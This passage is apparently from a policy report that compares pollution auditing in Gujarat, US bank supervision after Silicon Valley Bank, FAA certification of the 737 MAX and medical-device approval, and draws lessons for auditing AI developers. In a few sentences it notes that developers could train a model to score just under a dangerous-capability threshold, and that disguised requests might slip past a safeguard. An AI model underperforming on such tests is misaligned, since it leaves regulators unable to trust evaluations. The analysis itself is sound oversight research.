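In 1996 the state's High Court added yearly audits for plants with high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which measured its air and water pollution on three visits and reported to the Board. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

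Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards did not keep the auditors honest. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported. The Board did not trust the reports and hardly used them.

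The researchers and the Board randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new two-year system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

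Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut that figure to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the main problem was how plants hired and paid auditors, not the auditors' skill.

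About six months after the last audits, pollution from plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

The Board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The Board threatened closure or disconnected the plant in over 70 percent of cases where inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 50 percent over the limit. The plants that risked the most from an honest report cut their pollution, while the others mostly did not.

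The experiment changed four things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the fall in pollution, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to about 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that over a longer period the college engineers might begin to collude with the auditors.

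A state could copy Gujarat by fixing the price of AI audits, paying for them from a common fund and assigning the auditors itself. Illinois will instead let developers hire their own. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields such as financial auditing, where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and the same applies to AI. Assigning auditors at random would also be less useful in a market with few qualified firms, because the draw might often be between two or three, some of them with conflicts of interest.

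The repeat checks would need more adaptation. In Gujarat the engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods, which exposes invented figures but not a bad method. A second team that repeated the invalid safeguard test exactly would get the same reassuring result, so it would have to attack the safeguards in its own way. But it might succeed through greater skill or luck, which would make it harder to justify paying auditors according to how closely their results matched the second team's.

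### What happened when inspectors came more often

The second experiment, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), ran alongside the first and tested the Board's own inspections. It doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the Board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. According to the summary published with the replication data, inspectors cited these plants for violations about twice as often, but the Board was no more likely to penalise them.

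The researchers' explanation is that random visits went to the wrong plants. When the Board chose where to go, it concentrated on the plants it thought dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst might get ten. Random visits found fewer extreme violators, which were the plants the Board was willing to punish. In a simulation based on the experiment, inspections the Board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

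That estimate comes from a model of how the Board and the plants behave, and no one has tested it directly. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board had poor information about which plants were dirtiest, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce pollution further. The first experiment suggests one way to improve that information, since the Board could use honest audit reports to decide where to send its inspectors.

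There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could inspect them all and use its discretion to choose which models and claims to test. A rule that required a fixed number of tests on every claim would spread scarce experts thinly, much as the random visits did. But discretion would leave more room for harassment and favouritism. Random checks still seem right for the auditors' work, where the aim is to make every auditor expect that someone may repeat the test.

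Officials can also follow a rule about when to become stricter. The economist Gautam Gowrisankaran describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency designates repeat offenders as high priority violators, which exposes them to closer scrutiny and larger penalties. Companies therefore know in advance that their record will affect how officials treat them.

### How bank supervisors escalate

Each American bank's main federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and many banks also have a state supervisor. Teams of examiners work with the largest banks all year, often in the banks' offices. They read internal reports, meet managers regularly and examine particular subjects in detail, such as whether the bank could meet a sudden wave of withdrawals. Anthropic compared the access it gave METR's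 staff in October 2026 to that of these resident examiners.

If they find a fault, they can take steps that become progressively more severe.

| Step | What it requires | Does the public know? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Nothing; the bank may ignore the suggestion | No |
| Matter requiring attention, or requiring immediate attention | The bank's board must see that the fault is corrected | No |
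| Memorandum of understanding | The bank agrees in writing to a list of corrections | Usually not |
| Cease-and-desist order, called a consent order if the bank agrees to it | The bank must stop a practice or repair its effects, and can be fined if it disobeys | Yes, as a rule |
| End of deposit insurance, or closure | The bank can seldom continue | Yes |

Bank supervisors can issue a temporary order before finishing their case if a practice is likely to make the bank insolvent or seriously weaken it. They can also fine banks and individual staff.

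Capital rules leave officials much less choice. A bank's capital is roughly its assets minus its debts. This is the owners' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, Congress tied specific restrictions to specific levels of capital. A bank that falls below the minimum must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on its growth and on payments to shareholders. The restrictions tighten as capital falls. Once a bank's tangible equity, the strictest measure of its capital, falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators must generally put it into receivership within 90 days.

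### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invested in them. It grew quickly after 2019 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. In March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the state closed the bank on March 10. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the blog beSpacific.

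The Federal Reserve counted 31 open supervisory findings at Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed. Other banks had around 10, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The Fed had issued 54 since 2019, so the bank had apparently corrected about 23 to the examiners' satisfaction. The oldest open finding dated from June 2019.

The table shows the main steps in the last 16 months.

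| Date | What supervisors did | Time left before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, two of them urgent; all six were still open at the end | 16 months |
| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings about the board, risk management and internal audit | 9 months |
| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's ratings, which created a presumption that they would require a memorandum of understanding | Nearly 7 months |
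| November 2022 | Issued their only finding about interest-rate risk | Nearly 4 months |
| December 2022 | Told senior Fed officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that the bank's bonds had lost much value | 3 months |
| March 2023 | Still had the memorandum of understanding in draft | None |

The supervisors could have acted sooner. In late 2021 they considered lowering the bank's rating for management and controls but decided they did not yet have enough evidence, partly because an earlier team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before. In interviews, Fed staff said they had felt pressure for several years to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting, although no written policy told them to. In 2021 the supervisors also told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped the idea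 because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

The Fed's supervision did not keep pace with Silicon Valley Bank's growth. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for its stricter supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer scrutiny of the bank by at least three years. When the bank crossed the new threshold in 2021, the Fed had to assemble a new team to supervise it. The Fed was short of supervisors overall, too. From 2016 to 2022, bank assets grew by 37 percent while its supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Fed's inspector general, likewise found that the supervisory approach had not evolved with the bank's risks.

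Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wrote in a letter accompanying the review that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve (2023)). He first blamed the bank's managers and board for failing to manage basic risks. According to the letter, supervisors had the power to order changes but were slow to use it.

The list of findings also supports a different criticism, that examiners may have spent too much effort on real problems that did not cause the bank to fail. Of the 31 findings, 15 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. But the six findings about withdrawals did concern the way the bank failed, so the supervisors had not entirely missed the relevant problems.

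Federal Reserve staff in Washington also checked the Fed's own supervisors. Every year from 2019 to 2022, they rated the supervision programmes of the San Francisco Fed, which oversaw Silicon Valley Bank, "Strong" or "Effective". They relied on judgements about plans and staff, whereas the engineers in Gujarat checked auditors by measuring the pollution again. A regulator that checks AI auditors only by reading their plans and procedures could also rate poor auditing highly.

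One bank failure is not enough evidence to judge whether supervision works. Supervisors keep their findings secret, so the public hears about the problems they handled badly but seldom about those they persuaded banks to fix.

### Narrower powers since 2025

Officials who took over after the failure agree that supervision was too slow, but many think examiners were doing too much of the wrong work. In an October 2025 memo, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and avoid "devoting excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" (Fortune (2025)). Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision that year, said the Fed was not narrowing its focus but "sharpening it" (Federal Reserve (2025)).

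Under the Federal Reserve's new principles, examiners must state exactly what is wrong and what would correct it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*. They should normally close a finding once the bank's internal auditors confirm the correction, provided that examiners rate those auditors satisfactory. Silicon Valley Bank would have failed that condition from May 2022, when examiners criticised its internal audit, but it might have met it before then. A similar rule for AI developers would let a company's own safety staff certify that they had corrected a flawed test.

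The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, updated in April 2026, lets examiners raise lesser shortcomings only as non-binding observations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the changes favour the banks on balance (*Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026).

The OCC and the FDIC went further and wrote their limits into a regulation, which took effect on November 2, 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Fed did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

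Under the regulation, the agencies can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" only if the practice departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to do so if it continues. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund also counts as harm. To issue a matter requiring attention, examiners need only show that the practice could reasonably be expected to cause such harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or that the bank has broken a banking law. Anything less is an observation, which need not go to the bank's board, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). A bank must act on a matter requiring attention, but failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe practice. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, does not clearly let officials order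 a correction at all.

Some commenters on the draft objected that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent, and that the test would keep officials from addressing unlikely but very damaging risks. The OCC and FDIC answer in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that a "likely" harm must be more than possible but needs no stated probability. They also argue that their easier test would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, because throughout 2022 officials could have regarded a sharp rise in interest rates as reasonably foreseeable.

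That is probably right, but it does not show that the new rule would have helped. Examiners could already have made such a finding under the looser standards of 2022, and they made only one, in November. If the problem was that staff felt they needed too much proof, a rule that requires more proof could make it worse. The agencies' best reply is that examiners with fewer minor findings to pursue would have more time for the serious ones.

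One commenter who supported the rule fairly complained that, under the old system, supervisors had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private demands on individual banks. The rule requires examiners to base their findings on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and to share that basis with the bank, which makes arbitrary demands easier to challenge.

Staff cuts have also reduced the number of experienced examiners at each of the three agencies, according to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*. Well-rated banks supervised by the Fed can now go 18 months between examinations instead of 12 if they have less than $6 billion in assets, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). The previous limit was $3 billion.

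In October 2026 Bowman announced that the Fed would divide supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader. She cited a preliminary outside review of the Silicon Valley Bank failure and said that the growing number of committees had delayed action and obscured who was responsible, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The reorganization addresses the delay more directly than the narrower tests do, because the memorandum of understanding had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, two divisions in Washington and the state regulator. These offices also waited to see whether coming examinations would add to it.

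An AI regulator that copied the 2026 rule would struggle with the invalid safeguard test. Officials could not issue an order, because nobody could say that a catastrophe was likely. They might be able to make a formal finding, since a skilled attack on a popular model is reasonably foreseeable. But they would also have to show that the developer had departed from generally accepted standards, and AI testing has few of those. Otherwise they could only make a suggestion. The rule's separate ground for losses to the insurance fund offers a more useful idea for AI. The agencies' example is a bank with poor plans for raising emergency cash, which may do no harm until a crisis comes. Similarly, an untested safeguard may cause no damage until a skilled attacker arrives.

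### Automatic triggers and official discretion

Automatic capital limits were supposed to prevent the kind of delay seen at Silicon Valley Bank, but they work only if measured capital reflects the danger. The bank's official capital did not, because the rules let the bank leave out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. The official figure stayed well above the minimum, so the limits never took effect. In August 2022, supervisors rated the bank's capital satisfactory in the same letter that criticised its management.

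In Gujarat, once plants knew that a pollution reading above the limit could get them into trouble, auditors supplied false readings just below it. An AI rule that imposed restrictions when a model reached a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities would put similar pressure on testers. Developers could train a model to score slightly lower, or stop prompting it once its score neared the threshold. Independent testers would reduce this problem, but they still lack an agreed test that tracks the danger.

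Triggers based on events are harder to manipulate, because it is a matter of record whether a developer has missed a deadline, refused access or left an urgent finding open for six months. If bank law had required a binding order whenever an urgent finding stayed open for that long, the November 2021 findings would have led to an order in May 2022, ten months before the bank failed. The bank had done most of its growing by then, so a cap on growth would have achieved little, but an order to build up cash or reduce its exposure to interest rates might have saved it.

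The Fed did have a partial trigger of this kind. The lower rating in August 2022 created a presumption that the bank would have to sign a memorandum of understanding. But officials could rebut the presumption, the memorandum had no deadline, and they were still drafting it when the bank failed. For AI, the regulator would need a deadline as well as the developer. If an auditor found the reply to a serious finding inadequate, officials would keep their discretion, but the law could require them to issue an order within, say, 30 days or publish their reasons for not doing so.

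Automatic rules also do harm when they are wrong. A six-month rule would treat a half-finished repair of an ageing computer system like a refusal to act, and some of the problems found at the bank would reasonably have taken longer to correct. Auditors might also avoid calling a fault urgent if they knew that doing so would trigger an automatic response. Automatic rules are therefore better suited to steps that impose little burden, such as repeating a test, than to withdrawing a model, which should depend on an official's judgement.

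### Secret findings

Silicon Valley Bank's customers and investors did not know about its 31 open findings. Supervisors keep such findings secret partly so that banks will speak frankly to them, and partly because news of a weakness can cause the failure they want to prevent. If the Fed had announced in November 2021 that the bank was badly prepared for withdrawals, depositors might have withdrawn their money at once.

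Secrecy also protected the supervisors, because investors, journalists and members of Congress could not ask why urgent findings had stayed open for over a year or why a memorandum took seven months to draft. The Fed published the list of findings only after the bank had failed. The SEC's reviews of company accounts seem to have affected companies more once it began to publish its letters, though banks might react differently because they can suffer a run.

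Publishing the details of an AI developer's weak safeguard is as dangerous as publishing that a bank is short of cash. But news of overdue findings would not make all of a developer's customers leave at once, and the company would not collapse if some did. A regulator could therefore publish how many serious findings each developer has open, how old they are and whether officials have acted on them, and withhold the technical details until the developer has fixed the fault. Even a count would give attackers a hint about which company to try. The risk would be smaller if the regulator published a single count covering testing, security and management, so that outsiders could not tell which kind of finding was open.

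## Approval before use in aircraft and medical devices

Silicon Valley Bank and the factories in Gujarat were already operating when officials found fault with them. An aircraft manufacturer must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before an airline can carry passengers in a new design, and makers of heart stents and hip implants face a similar requirement. Salvador and Amodei both use aviation as their model for regulating AI.

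Aviation's safety record explains the appeal of approval before use. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but the cause was not a fault in the airliner's design. Approval does not explain all of this record, because pilot training, air traffic control and crash investigation also make flying safer.

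### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA's approval has three parts: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate confirming that a particular finished aircraft is safe to operate. Manufacturers normally issue airworthiness certificates themselves, under authority from the FAA, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

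Type certification begins with the certification basis, a list of the rules that the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA can add special conditions. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, laboratory test, simulator session or test flight. The FAA issues the certificate once it accepts the evidence for every requirement.

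A new version of an old aircraft needs only an amended certificate. Generally, only the changed parts must meet the latest rules. Airlines like this arrangement because pilots who already fly the older version may need little extra training. But the arrangement also gives the manufacturer a reason to describe its changes as small.

Congress requires the FAA to delegate some of these checks to manufacturers, Good Morning America reported in 2020. At Boeing, a special unit of employees represents the FAA when checking whether a design meets the rules. This gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but it also means that Boeing pays the people who judge its safety claims.

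### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, while competing with a new Airbus model. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

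Boeing's safety claim for the 737 MAX was, in effect, that pilots would recognise a false activation of its MCAS flight-control software and correct it in time. Federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to.

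Boeing also kept MCAS out of the FAA's closest scrutiny by not classifying it as safety-critical. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff planned to describe it as part of an existing function to avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed with the plan. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about a faulty sensor and repeated activations, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

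The FAA approved the MAX on March 8, 2017. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches to use. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

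Prior approval had failed, and so did the FAA's first attempt at correction. In November 2018 it issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots what to do if the nose kept dropping, but didn't name MCAS. The next month the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It could have grounded the aircraft then, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them only after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

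| Date | What the FAA did | Kind of power | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Approved the MAX design | Prior approval | The flaw entered service |
| November 2018 | Ordered new instructions for pilots | Mild corrective order | A second crash four months later |
| March 2019 | Grounded every MAX under its authority | Order to stop | Boeing redesigned MCAS, and flights resumed after 20 months |
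| January 2024 | Grounded some MAX 9 aircraft, then limited production of all MAX models | Orders to stop and to restrict | Boeing had to show better quality before it could build more |

The grounding worked because it stopped the flights and put the burden of proof back on Boeing. The revised MCAS software compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly, and pilots must train in a simulator for a failure. A corrected statement about MCAS would have helped pilots, most of whom had not known it existed, but it would not have removed the flaw.

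Boeing and the FAA suggested that the approval had complied with the regulations. Peter DeFazio, the committee's Democratic chairman, replied that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so readers might discount some of its harsher judgements, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2021. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

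An AI approval scheme could fail in the same way. In the safeguard example, suppose the developer had also tried a few disguised requests, seen them succeed, and left those results out of its application. The approval board would see only the plainly worded test. A good reviewer would ask for a harder test, but a reviewer who had accepted the developer's argument that the safeguard was unimportant might not look at the test at all.

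### Reform and its limits

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, including those that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of critical features. It must also vet the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the act forbids managers to interfere with their work. These changes address the main reasons the FAA did not learn the truth about MCAS.

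The new law did not immediately change the culture. The inspector general's 2021 review concluded that Boeing's unit still did not ensure that its members were independent enough. The FAA was also short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce interference, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one for the FAA to update its rule on changed versions of older aircraft.

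In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43 percent of responding FAA employees said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and almost half expected that nobody would address safety concerns. The survey recorded opinions, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to answer. But the committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts after Boeing objected.

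In January 2021, almost four years after the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the agency about MCAS. Most of the money went to airlines, $500 million went to the victims' families, and about $244 million was a criminal fine.

### The limit on production

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers had reinstalled the plug without the four bolts that should have held it. The design did not cause the accident this time, so stricter type certification would not have prevented it.

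The FAA grounded similar aircraft for inspection and capped MAX production at 38 a month, a step that Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026) calls unprecedented. In October 2025 the agency let Boeing build 42 a month. It agreed to 47 in May 2026 after inspectors reviewed the production lines, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. That article describes the cap as lifted in 2025, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* says output was capped at 42 until the May 2026 decision. Either way, Boeing got the FAA's agreement before each increase.

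Boeing has not yet raised production as far as it is now allowed to. By September 2026 it was taking longer than planned to stabilize 737 MAX output at 47 a month because wing production lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing has also prepared an additional assembly line, which cleared a regulatory hurdle in November, but it must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

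The production limit of 38 MAX aircraft a month hurt Boeing more than the proposed fine. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA sought $3.1 million for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including those connected with the door plug. One MAX sells for many times that amount. Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike, so the cap did not always restrict output. But it gave Boeing a reason to fix its manufacturing problems so that it could later raise production, while aircraft already in service could keep flying.

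The FAA has also returned some work it had taken back from Boeing. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of quality problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) says the quality findings were comparable over eight months, so in July 2026 it let Boeing issue all of them again.

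An AI regulator could run a similar trial, in which officials and a developer's staff take turns testing new versions of a model and the developer gets more freedom if their findings match. But Boeing knew that officials were comparing the results, so its staff may have been more careful than they will be in later years. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits, which is the right precaution.

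These later orders drew some of their force from prior approval. Boeing needs the FAA's permission to build and deliver aircraft, so the FAA could limit that permission without first winning a lawsuit. A regulator of AI developers could have the same leverage without approving each model beforehand if a statute let it restrict models after release, as European Union law does.

### Two gates for medical devices

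Only the FAA approves aircraft in the United States, so it is hard to tell how American aviation would have fared under looser rules. Medical devices allow a comparison because the same implant is often subject to different rules in the United States and Europe.

In the United States, the riskiest new devices need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The maker must show that the device is safe and effective, which often requires a large randomised trial. Most devices of moderate risk take a shorter route, known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

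European governments instead designate private organisations, called notified bodies, to certify devices. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it. The rules in force until 2021 required that a device was likely to be safe and to perform as intended, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016). Matthew Grennan and Robert Town wrote in a summary for the LSE of their research that a laboratory test or a small trial with no comparison group was often sufficient evidence.

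In a 2016 study in the medical journal BMJ, Thomas Hwang of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues compared devices approved first in Europe with those approved first in the United States. They identified 309 heart, nerve and bone devices that gained European approval between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Alerts or recalls affected 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27 percent) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14 percent). After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that the European-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.2.

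Devices were not randomly assigned to the two routes. About a third of the 309 had no American approval in the period, and some of their makers may have expected the FDA to reject the devices. An alert is also a warning sign and does not by itself show that patients were harmed.

### Why the European-first devices had more trouble

One possible reason is that the first market to use a device is likely to discover its flaws, and the maker can correct them before selling it elsewhere. Hwang and his colleagues linked earlier introduction to greater risk. If timing is the whole explanation, American patients benefited partly because European patients had used the devices first. AI developers often release a model in most countries at once, so no country can wait and learn from the others.

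A weaker standard of evidence could also explain the gap, but not for every device. Of the study's devices with American approval, only 21 percent had gone through a full new premarket approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Another 40 percent took the 510(k) route, and 37 percent were changes to devices that the FDA had already approved. The FDA probably did not require a large new trial for many of these devices either.

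The best evidence that testing matters comes from stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European hospitals' use of stents that were undergoing American trials with their use of stents that were not. The quality of both groups was similarly uncertain at first. As trial results came in, use of the stents being tested rose and became steadier, while use of the others did neither. European doctors were apparently learning from tests that American officials had required.

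This research measures doctors' choices and provides little evidence about recalls. Grennan and Town note that both regions required evidence of safety, so they could study only the effect of extra evidence about how well a device works. Their result therefore supports demanding better tests more than giving any particular official a veto.

The choice of notified body may also matter, because a manufacturer that dislikes one body's questions can try another. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant modelled on one that its maker had recalled, and found a notified body willing to certify it. This is only one case, and the journalists were looking for a lenient assessor, but any manufacturer could have done the same.

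Secrecy makes these explanations harder to separate. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012), a review of research on both systems, describes an attempt to get data from 192 British manufacturers, only four of whom supplied it. The evidence behind European certificates was not public, so *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) had to estimate it from Austrian reviews made for another purpose.

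Recall rates are also a poor measure of how well a regulator works. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017. Devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices, despite the stricter review, presumably because they were more dangerous to begin with. The lighter route has problems too, since 78 percent of the devices in the FDA's most serious recalls over five years had not counted as high-risk when they came to market, according to *Medical Device Regulation*, a commentary on the review by Kramer and colleagues. Boeing's early classification of MCAS similarly spared a dangerous product the closest scrutiny.

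### What patients lost by waiting

In the BMJ study, the median gap between the two regions was just over three years for devices that needed a full new premarket approval in the United States and one month for 510(k) devices. Wild and colleagues found a gap of three to seven years for ten heart treatments. The delay harmed patients who needed one of these devices and for whom it would have worked.

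Stents give the most complete account of what people gained in return.

| Coronary stents, 2004–2013 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to a doctor, on average | 11 | 39 |
| Devices with a published clinical trial | 85% of those the FDA approved | 20% of those sold only in the EU |
| Average patients in a published trial | 1,313 | 280 |
| Access to devices sold in both markets | 10 months later | 10 months earlier |

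Grennan and Town estimate that stent trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe then required, close to the length the FDA required, would have produced the greatest total benefit. More testing could have raised the benefits of the European stent market by 3 to 7 percent. They warn against applying these figures to other products.

The length of that ideal trial is a problem for AI. If a developer releases a new model every two months, eight successors would have appeared by the end of a 16-month trial. The developer would have to release models much less often, or the tests would have to be much faster. Stent trials take so long partly because doctors must recruit patients, a step AI testers can often skip.

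Grennan and Town also modelled a system that collected better data after approval. European hospitals had no systematic way to connect each stent with what later happened to the patient, so doctors learned almost nothing from using the stents. If monitoring after sale were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the benefits would rise by 15 to 18 percent. Real monitoring costs money, so this is an upper limit, but it still strengthens the case for light approval followed by close supervision, at least for products whose failures are frequent enough to count and small enough to survive.

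### Breast implants filled with the wrong gel

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before they arrived. French health inspectors found the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud in 2013.

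TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had been negligent, until an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that it had.

PIP lied, whereas many of the devices in the BMJ study probably failed without any dishonesty by their makers. If PIP had used the proper gel in trials and changed it later, longer trials would not have exposed it, but a surprise visit or a laboratory test of an implant bought from a hospital might have. The engineers who took unannounced readings in Gujarat made similar checks.

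The European Union adopted a stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017. It requires more clinical evidence, surprise inspections at least once every five years, and an extra opinion from independent experts on some of the riskiest implants. Governments also had to reassess every notified body before it could certify devices under the new rules.

The reform is still incomplete. It was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU delayed it for a year because of the pandemic. Too few notified bodies qualified in time, and manufacturers warned that hospitals would run out of devices. In 2023 the EU let many older devices stay on sale under their old certificates, until the end of 2027 for the riskiest and 2028 for the rest, as long as their makers were applying for new ones. Some implants could still be on sale under the old rules 17 years after inspectors uncovered the fraud.

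A government that made AI approval compulsory before it had enough assessors would face the same choice between a shortage of products and a postponed rule. Developers would have a strong argument for postponement, because customers would already depend on their models.

### Agreed tests

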